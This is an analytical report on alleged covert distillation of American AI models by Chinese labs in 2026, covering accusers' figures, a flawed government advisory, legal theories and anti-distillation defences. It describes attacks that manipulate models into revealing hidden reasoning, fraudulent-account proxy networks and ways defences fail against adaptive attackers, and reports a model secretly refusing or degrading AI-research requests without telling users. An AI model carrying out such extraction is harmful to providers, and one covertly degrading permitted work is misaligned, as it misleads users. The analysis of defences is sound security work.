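On 10 June, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It called this the largest known distillation attack on the company. Music Business Worldwide reports that the letter arrived the day before a Senate Banking Committee hearing. Anthropic also used the letter to ask Congress to close loopholes in the chip export rules, help American labs share information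 about threats, and penalise the labs responsible. Its figures could be accurate, but an independent count would be useful because alarming figures help its case for these measures.

### Anthropic's September report

In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them. The table shows these alongside Anthropic's earlier figures, all of which are minimums.

| Lab | February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
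|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No count |
| SenseTime | – | – | No count |

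The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are also hard to reconcile. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate held until 5 June, about 128 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come in the following eight weeks, at about 2.3 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but it would mean that Alibaba more than tripled its daily collection in the weeks after Anthropic wrote to the senators. Anthropic may instead have found traffic from May that it had missed the first time. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

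The number of exchanges may also exceed the number of training examples, because the labs may not have saved every exchange for training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

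The other labs also used Claude for a mix of purposes. Alibaba allegedly collected Claude's reasoning for its Qwen models, but it also used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and study model designs. In most of its requests, Zhipu asked Claude to clean up text the lab had already collected. Xiaomi gave Claude recorded sessions between its own models and their users, and kept the results as training data. The totals therefore measure how heavily the labs used Claude, and the number of new examples they gained was probably much smaller.

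Identifying the labs is difficult because many other people use the same middlemen. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that serves people in China who cannot buy American models directly, including students, professors, hobbyists and software developers. Suppliers register accounts in bulk, and "transfer stations" forward customers' requests and hide where they came from. Some stations also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model makers.

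SCSP cautions that a relay's presence does not prove that every customer is distilling. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Some accounts in the pools that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To count any one lab's exchanges, Anthropic had to separate them from everyone else's. Alibaba's were probably easier to identify because its software allegedly put the same instruction into each request. Although SCSP is sympathetic to the companies' complaint, it describes the February and June figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

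It is more certain that large covert campaigns took place than exactly how large they were. Google and OpenAI also reported Chinese campaigns against their models in February, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would all have to be badly mistaken if no such campaigns took place. But the accusations are not fully independent. The three companies have agreed to share information about distillation, and Anthropic passes its findings to the authorities, so a later accuser may be repeating part of an earlier report.

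### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Anthropic's reports mention all of these companies except StepFun.

Their account of DeepSeek is inconsistent. They say DeepSeek took data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

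| Models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek | Released | Before R1? | By mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

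The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not the names of any OpenAI models. The agencies probably meant small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

Loose naming may explain part of the problem. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025 and an updated R1 in May, and could have trained both on answers from Claude 3.7 or an early Gemini 2.5. But Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September, so DeepSeek could not have collected anything from it by mid-2025, and either the period or the list is wrong.

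The list offers little support for the claim about the original R1, the model that started the dispute. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to train R1, but neither was a reasoning model. The obvious teacher would have been o1, which the agencies do not list. They also leave mathematics out of the nine skills they say DeepSeek took, although R1 did especially well at it. DeepSeek may still have used o1, but the advisory gives no evidence that it did.

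Similar doubts arise about the other companies. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the claim makes sense only for a later update. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would have been of little use in 2025. They also include GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download and use, so training on its answers is ordinary distillation and requires no false account.

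The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Uren reports that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the US government had lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and that customers would get access again. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* gives 16 July as K3's release date. Moonshot would therefore have had only about two weeks to use Fable 5, plus any time it had with the model before the controls.

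Anthropic's September report does not support this claim either. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and the lab it describes trying to distil Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic runs Fable and is in the best position to see who uses it, though the agencies may know something Anthropic does not, or Anthropic may have left something out.

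The advisory cites only one source for its allegations against DeepSeek, the company's own technical report on V3, and cites it for the published training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies call that figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. They may hold intelligence they cannot publish, but the dates are among the few details readers can check, and several are wrong or need a generous reading. The advisory is therefore poor evidence about which models were distilled from which. The agencies base their broadest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of requests a lab sends does not show how much the answers improved its models.

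### OpenAI's case against people linked to Moonshot

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which customers are not supposed to see. It had first noticed the campaign in early July. The operators manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Business Today adds that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts. OpenAI believes people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign but is not sure that all the operators belonged to one group.

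OpenAI did not disclose which models the requests targeted, how often they succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The number of requests is tiny compared with Anthropic's figures. Moonshot released Kimi K3 before the July spike, so those requests could have helped only a later model or update.

Independent security researchers have confirmed part of this account. In a paper dated 10 August, they showed that they could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran their tests in early July, and the same attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged their report. The evidence that Moonshot exploited this weakness still comes from the companies, but two of them have accused it separately. Anthropic accuses both Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a similar technique on Claude.

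### The documents Reuters found

The Reuters review, published in November 2026, instead draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, many of them public. Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong and Alibaba papers, The Straits Times describes a February 2026 paper from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on those plans to do the same. Other records describe software that automates the process and specialist workers who prepare the training material.

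A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, keep the answer if it is useful, and train on it as often as it likes.

The documents are good evidence that training on American models' output is common in China and that many who do it see no reason to hide it. They reveal little about the covert campaigns, because companies that open thousands of false accounts do not describe doing so in papers or patents.

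The agencies said Beijing was probably aware of the distillation. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports distillation for industrial uses, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce the need for computing power. But Reuters found no instruction to distil American models, and officials could have known about the practice, and even liked the results, without ordering it.

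The people Reuters interviewed disagreed about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Another source said Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

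### How the accused have replied

In July, before the detailed accusations of September, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. When the advisory appeared, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Alibaba also did not respond to Reuters in November.

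The Chinese government has replied more fully. In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the advisory baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard because American developers have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology, though Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) records that she had not read the reports in question. The state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*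 that the agencies had provided no evidence.

The complaint about evidence is partly fair. The agencies published assertions and lists of models, and some entries cannot be right. Anthropic has published more, including counts, time periods and descriptions of each lab's methods, but not its logs.

Distillation is a standard technique, and the agencies themselves call it legitimate, but this defence does not answer the main charge, which is that the labs used false accounts and hid who they were. The double-standard argument does not answer it either. If American developers trained on Chinese models whose owners had published the weights under a licence that allowed it, they deceived nobody. The ministry would have a better case if it could name an American company that had used false accounts or broken a Chinese provider's terms.

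Chinese officials seem to have been more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

After Anthropic's February post, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that online commentators had little sympathy for a company with its own record of taking data. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Music publishers are also suing it for training on song lyrics, which Anthropic defends as fair use. This record makes Anthropic an unsympathetic accuser, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese labs used false accounts.

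### Breach of contract or theft of a secret

Reuters writes that distillation is not illegal. That is true of the technique, but a lab's legal position depends on how it got the other model's answers and what kind of answers they were.

A contract claim is more straightforward. The provider has to show that the lab accepted its terms and then broke them. But in a covert campaign the account usually belongs to a middleman or an invented person, so the provider must first prove that the lab was behind it. If SenseTime only bought transcripts, it may never have had a contract with Anthropic covering them. A provider that wins still has to quantify its loss and collect the money, possibly from a company whose assets are in China. Alibaba would be easier to reach than most, since it is listed in New York and does business in the United States. When Lichtenberg wrote in February, Anthropic had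 not announced a lawsuit against any of the three labs it had just named.

Trade-secret law offers stronger remedies but is harder to apply. Under the US federal statute, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, the information must be valuable because it is secret, and the defendant must have acquired it by improper means. The statute counts misrepresentation as improper but explicitly allows reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions). A distiller would argue that it had reverse-engineered a publicly available product, and the provider would argue that using false accounts was misrepresentation.

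A provider has a weak trade-secret claim over ordinary answers because, as Sokhansanj argued, it sells them to anyone with an account. But OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' reasoning from customers and encrypt it, so a court could more easily accept that they tried to keep it secret. If the allegations about extracted reasoning are true, Moonshot and DeepSeek are more exposed to a trade-secret claim than a lab that collected only final answers. A court would still have to decide whether a model's reasoning about a customer's own question is a valuable secret belonging to the company that runs the model.

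Some of the alleged conduct is criminal regardless of how the models' answers are used. Anthropic says that proxy services pay with stolen credit cards and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. The operators of those services would be the obvious defendants. To charge a lab, a prosecutor would have to show that it knew about the stolen cards or keys.

US officials have mostly been careful with the word "theft". The NSA, CISA and FBI described breaches of terms of use in their advisory. Commerce Department officials told their counterparts in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation that crosses the line into such theft, which implies that some distillation does not. The distinction matters in diplomacy as well as in court, because Beijing can leave a breach of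 contract to the companies involved, while theft is the only thing Chinese officials have said they might act against.

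## Whether providers and governments can stop covert distillation

The correct, clearly explained answers that customers pay for are also good training examples, so a provider cannot sell them without supplying material for distillation. It can still withhold output that customers do not need, turn away customers who look like distillers, or make its answers harder to learn from. OpenAI and Anthropic report that they have sharply reduced the extraction of their models' hidden reasoning. Ordinary answers are much harder to protect, and governments have so far issued more warnings than punishments.

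### What each defence protects

In February, Anthropic published an approximate version of a prompt in which distillers asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with real data and transparent reasoning. Any business might send such a request. Anthropic became suspicious only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider can recognise a campaign like this far more easily than a single bad request, but only after it has sold some of the answers.

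| Defence | What it makes harder | What a distiller can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding reasoning traces | Learning how the model reached an answer | Final answers and summaries |
| Classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) | Tricking the model into revealing its reasoning | Answers to requests that look ordinary |
| Identity checks and account bans | Collecting answers on a large scale | Smaller collections, and answers bought from real customers |
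| Altered outputs | Training well on the answers | The answers, at lower quality |
| Watermarks | Denying afterwards that the answers were used | The answers |
| Restricted release | Getting any answers | Answers from models on general sale |

### Protecting the reasoning

Providers concentrate on hiding reasoning traces because distillers value them most and customers can usually manage without them. But a trace still has to leave the company in some form. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI avoids storing that reasoning by giving the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the model can read but the customer cannot, to send back with each request.

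Both companies now restrict where these copies work. OKDiario reports that OpenAI ties the reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it presented on 17 November, to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read this reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes similar limits on Claude. For example, only the organisation that sent a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting trace.

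The companies also use classifiers to catch attempts to make a model reveal its reasoning. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and also screens its output, including data that the model passes to other software. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a design the company had already used against requests for dangerous help. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes that earlier system, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because it does not refuse anybody. For example, if it flags 5% of honest requests and the second classifier wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system refuses one honest request in 2,000.

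Anthropic published its first results on 12 October. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls the evidence early. KultureGeek adds that Anthropic measured only its own platform and had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated, persistent attempt to beat the new defences. Measured extraction would also fall if distillers moved to another provider.

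Even a reduction of that size can leave a distiller with a useful amount of data. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges between May and July. If every exchange had yielded a trace, which is unlikely, a cut of 90% to 99% would still leave between 1.5 million and 15 million traces. Lambert put a typical fine-tuning set at about a million prompts. The same cut would reduce Xiaomi's alleged 400,000 exchanges to between 4,000 and 40,000, and Huang and colleagues needed only tens of thousands of examples from o1 to train a model that did well on difficult mathematics. The loss would matter more to a lab that wanted to improve its model at many things.

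OpenAI instead tested its defences by attacking them. It reports that automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* notes that these figures combine results from six attacking models, which adapted to the system's responses but had no access to its internals.

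A distiller who wants 100,000 traces needs about 185,000 attempts at a success rate of 54%, and 50 million at 0.2%. Each failure also gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. But a low average can hide a serious weakness. If 499 methods always fail and one always works, the average success rate is 0.2%, but a distiller who finds the working method needs only 100,000 attempts with it.

OpenAI's test was stronger than one with a fixed list of attacks, and the improvement is probably real. An outside team with time and money might still find a method that the six attacking models missed. The test also covered only hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's training experiment suggested that summaries of that reasoning may be nearly as useful as the reasoning itself to a lab that does further reinforcement learning.

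### Finding the accounts

Identity checks can stop some distillers before they collect anything. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up false accounts. It also looks for links between open accounts, such as similar wording, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer.

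These numbers are hard to interpret because more bans could mean either that OpenAI is catching a larger share of the false accounts or that distillers are opening more of them. Anthropic has said that a new account replaces each banned one. More informative measures would be how many answers an account collects before it is banned and how much the distiller pays for each.

Anthropic has tried to make distilling Claude more expensive. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company limits how much persistent abusers can use Claude and bills them for blocked queries. Under ordinary pricing, blocked queries might be free, so a distiller could keep trying until one worked.

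A distiller can also go through a company that resells the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their models on other companies' cloud platforms, and banning a customer from Anthropic's own site achieves little if that customer can return through a less careful reseller. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI next plans to protect the versions its partners host in the same way as its own products. OpenAI has also shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and with government. Sharing matters because a distiller who cannot get into the best-guarded service can use a competitor's model that is nearly as good.

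### Making answers harder to learn from

Some researchers have tried to protect the answers themselves, so that a customer can use them but a student model learns little. One such method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. Before choosing each token, the provider's software uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much each possible token would harm a student's training. It then gives each token the score

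ln(teacher's probability) / *T* + *λ* · (estimated harm to the student)

and makes tokens with higher scores more likely. *T* is the temperature from the earlier formula. If *λ* is zero, the model writes normally. As *λ* rises, the text becomes worse training data, but the model also makes more mistakes.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows how steep that trade-off is. On the math word problems in GSM8K, lowering the teacher's accuracy by 20% lowers the student's by about 40%. Few customers would accept a model that much worse at arithmetic.

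Even that protection depends on a weak distiller. The original test assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on the unprocessed answers. Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 problems, but let the distiller process the collected text before training. The student's accuracy rose significantly above the original result, with no further requests to the teacher. The researchers did not look for the strongest possible attack, so a determined lab would probably do better.

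They argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies three things about the distiller: how many requests it can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it do. These can vary independently. A lab with plenty of money but few good prompts can send each prompt many times. Another lab may have more prompts than its few accounts can send, so it has to choose which to use. An API may also return token probabilities as well as text. These were once widely available, but many providers have since restricted them.

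Libon and colleagues found that several published tests of trace rewriting, in which the provider edits the reasoning after the model has written it, also assumed a distiller who did not adapt. Allouah and colleagues tried a more capable student model, which gives more weight to the traces it can learn most from. According to Libon and colleagues, the defences worked significantly less well against this student than ordinary tests suggested.

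These experiments used small models and mostly simple mathematics, so they do not show how well altered outputs would protect a frontier model. But there is good reason to doubt defences tested only against passive opponents. Libon and colleagues point to earlier defences against jailbreaks and tampered images, which also did well in fixed tests and then failed against attackers who adapted. They worry that a government or company might rely on such a defence and neglect better ones.

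Providers already alter some outputs. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company was summarising the reasoning Claude writes between tool uses and secretly adding invented tool definitions to some sessions. No independent test has established how much either measure hinders distillation.

### Detecting a copy afterwards

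A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in its model's text. In one common design, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model picks words from one half slightly more often, which readers do not notice. If a student model trains on enough of this text, it may pick up a faint version of the bias, which the provider can look for in the student's output.

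Suppose the provider collects 10,000 words from a suspect model. Without a watermark, about 5,000 should come from the preferred half, with a standard deviation of 50. If 5,200 do, the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. In a sample of 1,000 words, the same 52% would be weak evidence. The provider therefore needs a lot of text from the suspect model, which is easy to get if the lab sells access or publishes the weights.

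A watermark has a good chance of reaching the student model only if it runs through ordinary text. In the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, refusals that depended on a secret trigger hardly passed to students through ordinary text, so a watermark that appeared only after a rare phrase would probably be lost too.

A watermark does not prevent copying. Finding one would show that a lab had trained on the provider's text but not how the lab got it, which is often the main question for a court or a sanctions office. The lab might have used false accounts, bought transcripts, or collected answers that customers had posted online. Still, a watermark that outside experts could check would be better evidence than the accusers have published so far, because it would not depend on logs that only the provider can see.

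### What a distiller can still use

Final answers remain the biggest gap in efforts to stop covert distillation. A follower can still collect working code, solved problems and well-written documents through an account that behaves like a normal customer's. It has to work more slowly or use more accounts, and it doesn't get the reasoning behind the answers. But it can still use the answers for fine-tuning and have its own model practise on similar tasks.

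A lab can also buy transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have purchased logs from legitimate accounts, where a classifier has nothing unusual to detect. The provider could forbid resale, but it would have to find the vendors before it could pursue them.

Open-weight models are another substitute. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. An outside lab can do the same, and it can also use on-policy distillation with an open-weight teacher. Such a teacher is usually weaker than the best closed model, but a weaker teacher does not always produce a worse student.

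Covert distillation can also add to this supply. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. If the allegation is true, any other lab can now learn those capabilities from GLM-5.3 without deceiving an American company, even if providers stop future distillation campaigns.

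Restricted release is the only defence in the table that withholds the answers themselves. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports on a partial version, in which OpenAI keeps some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities from the general public because of the risk of cyberattacks. The US government went further in June, when it ordered Anthropic to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for people who were not US citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026). It had lifted the controls on Fable 5 by the end of the month. Neither measure was mainly about distillation, as far as is publicly known, but both reduced what a foreign lab could collect. A company cannot restrict access much without giving up the sales that pay for its models.

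### What the defences cost honest users

Anthropic says that its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. If that is right, a company sending 10,000 legitimate requests a day could still have up to ten of them blocked. KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, so customers may be charged for legitimate requests that were never answered. Some customers have also had to adapt their software to the new rules on reasoning traces.

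A blocked request can do more damage when a model is in the middle of a long task. OpenAI warned that Astra's cyber safeguards could flag legitimate work as misuse and slow, pause or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. According to Axios, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the flagged action, but through the API the task stops. These safeguards are meant to prevent cyber misuse, not distillation, but OpenAI says its protections against distillation now resemble them more closely.

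Secret restrictions are worse because the customer does not know anything is wrong. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model refused, degraded or rerouted some requests for help with AI research, such as training competing language models or debugging AI code, without telling users. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company apologised after researchers objected, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restrictions but agreed to tell users when they applied. A researcher who unknowingly receives worse answers may draw false conclusions from an experiment, so visible refusals are better, even though they also show distillers which requests to avoid.

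Efforts to stop covert distillation could also hinder permitted distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum says helps companies make small models that run on a phone or do one task cheaply. Like a covert distiller, a business distilling with permission sends many similar requests, so a provider has to be able to tell them apart.

Providers lose some revenue when they block covert distillation. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which gives some reason to believe that it takes the problem seriously. A smaller provider with few customers would have a stronger motive to ignore it.

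### What governments have done

The US government has mostly warned companies and threatened distillers, as in the White House memo, Bessent's threat of sanctions and the joint advisory. Sokhansanj recounts that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on distillation in April. Members of Congress have also proposed sanctions and federal guidance.

The Commerce Department could also put a distiller on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending US goods or technology to listed companies. This would make it harder for the lab to get chips, but would not close the lab's false accounts. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025, but Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The threat of listing may work better against Alibaba, which has more American business to lose.

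Penalties also need reliable evidence about who did what. The impossible dates in the September advisory would make it a poor basis for them. Sokhansanj raises the more basic question of how much distillation contributes to the threat that new restrictions would address. If it contributes little, the restrictions could burden honest users and researchers without slowing Chinese labs much.

Anthropic argues that export controls on chips help against distillation because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. Training on a model's answers does require them, but collecting the answers through an API takes very little computing. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened controls on the chips that Chinese companies use through data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia,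 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US. The rule could limit a lab's ability to train on answers it has already collected, although it is not aimed at distillation.

Beijing could end much of the alleged conduct by ordering its companies to stop. It has little incentive to do so while Washington restricts those companies' access to chips, and it has threatened countermeasures. Chinese officials in Chengdu spoke only of acting against theft, so an agreement would depend on both sides accepting a definition of theft that covered using false accounts or extracting a model's reasoning.

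Trump and Xi's meetings have not produced an agreement on distillation. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but the article mentions no agreement on distillation. China's account of the meeting did not even mention AI chips, which had been among the most closely watched issues beforehand.

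According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Congress has even less time, because any distillation bill it has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that the Democrats control.

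## Published research and the spread of ideas

Even if providers could close every false account, an outside lab could still learn from what the leaders publish and announce. Economists use the term knowledge spillover for the benefit that one developer's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Distillation copies a particular model's abilities, and theft takes something its owner protects. With a spillover, the follower gets only an idea, usually lawfully, and has to build its own version. The leaders can also pick up ideas from the follower this way.

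### Why ideas leak

Any number of labs can use the same algorithm at once, whereas a chip can work on only one lab's training run at a time. If a rival learns the algorithm, the lab that discovered it can still use it and loses only its exclusive use. Secrecy is therefore the discoverer's main protection against rivals using the algorithm too.

A discovery is harder to keep secret once it is in a product, because the product shows rivals that the approach works. Epoch AI describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, named after the barrier Roger Bannister broke in 1954, in which other labs put far more effort into doing something themselves once they see it can be done.

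Suppose a lab can think of ten ways to solve a problem and needs a month to test each. If exactly one works, the lab will find it after 5.5 months on average. News that a rival has succeeded makes it much less likely that all ten will fail, and fear of that may have kept the lab from starting. The lab still does not know which one to try, but if the rival's announcement also rules out seven of the ten, the average falls to two months.

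Some ideas spread through conversation, without anyone copying a product or stealing a file. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) observes that engineers often need know-how so specialised that nobody has published it. Working it out in-house is slow and expensive, so they have a strong incentive to ask others in their profession, and the people most likely to know the answer often work for competitors.

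### What a lab needs in order to use an idea

An idea is useful only to someone who can understand it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) coined the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

They start with how individuals learn. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, because Pascal had given them the concepts. Similarly, firms that do their own research make better use of other people's. It also matters who in a firm has the knowledge. One researcher who understands a new paper achieves little if the colleagues who would have to act on it do not understand it, or if nobody knows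 whom to ask.

This ability builds up over time. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may be unable to develop this ability later, because it can no longer follow what others are doing. If a state outside an agreement had plenty of chips but no experienced researchers, it would therefore gain little from reading the leaders' papers, while DeepSeek or Alibaba would gain a great deal.

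Labs that read published research still have to run their own experiments. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could take finished methods from other labs' publications, they could skip most of those experiments. Some of the experiments may be attempts to invent something new, but probably not all of them are.

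### Evidence from other industries

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what he described as the first systematic study of how fast technological information leaks to rivals. He collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

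Even when imitators know how a product works, they still need time and money to learn to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a separate study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product legally cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven, it was no cheaper, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that did not appear in any patent. The figures for 14 of the 48 products are the innovators' own estimates, because no imitator had yet appeared.

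Patents made little difference to imitation. They raised its cost by a median of 11%, and 60% of the successful patented products were imitated within four years. For two of the unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper by requiring them to disclose how the product worked.

The total size of spillovers is harder to measure. If chemical firms all expand their research in the same decade and all prosper, they may be learning from one another, or the field may simply have become more promising. To separate these explanations, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used changes in federal and state tax incentives. A tax break gives a firm a reason to do more research even if its technology has not become more promising, so economists can look at what happens to other firms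 that use similar technology. Bloom and his coauthors also had to allow for an opposite effect, since a competitor's research can take away a firm's customers.

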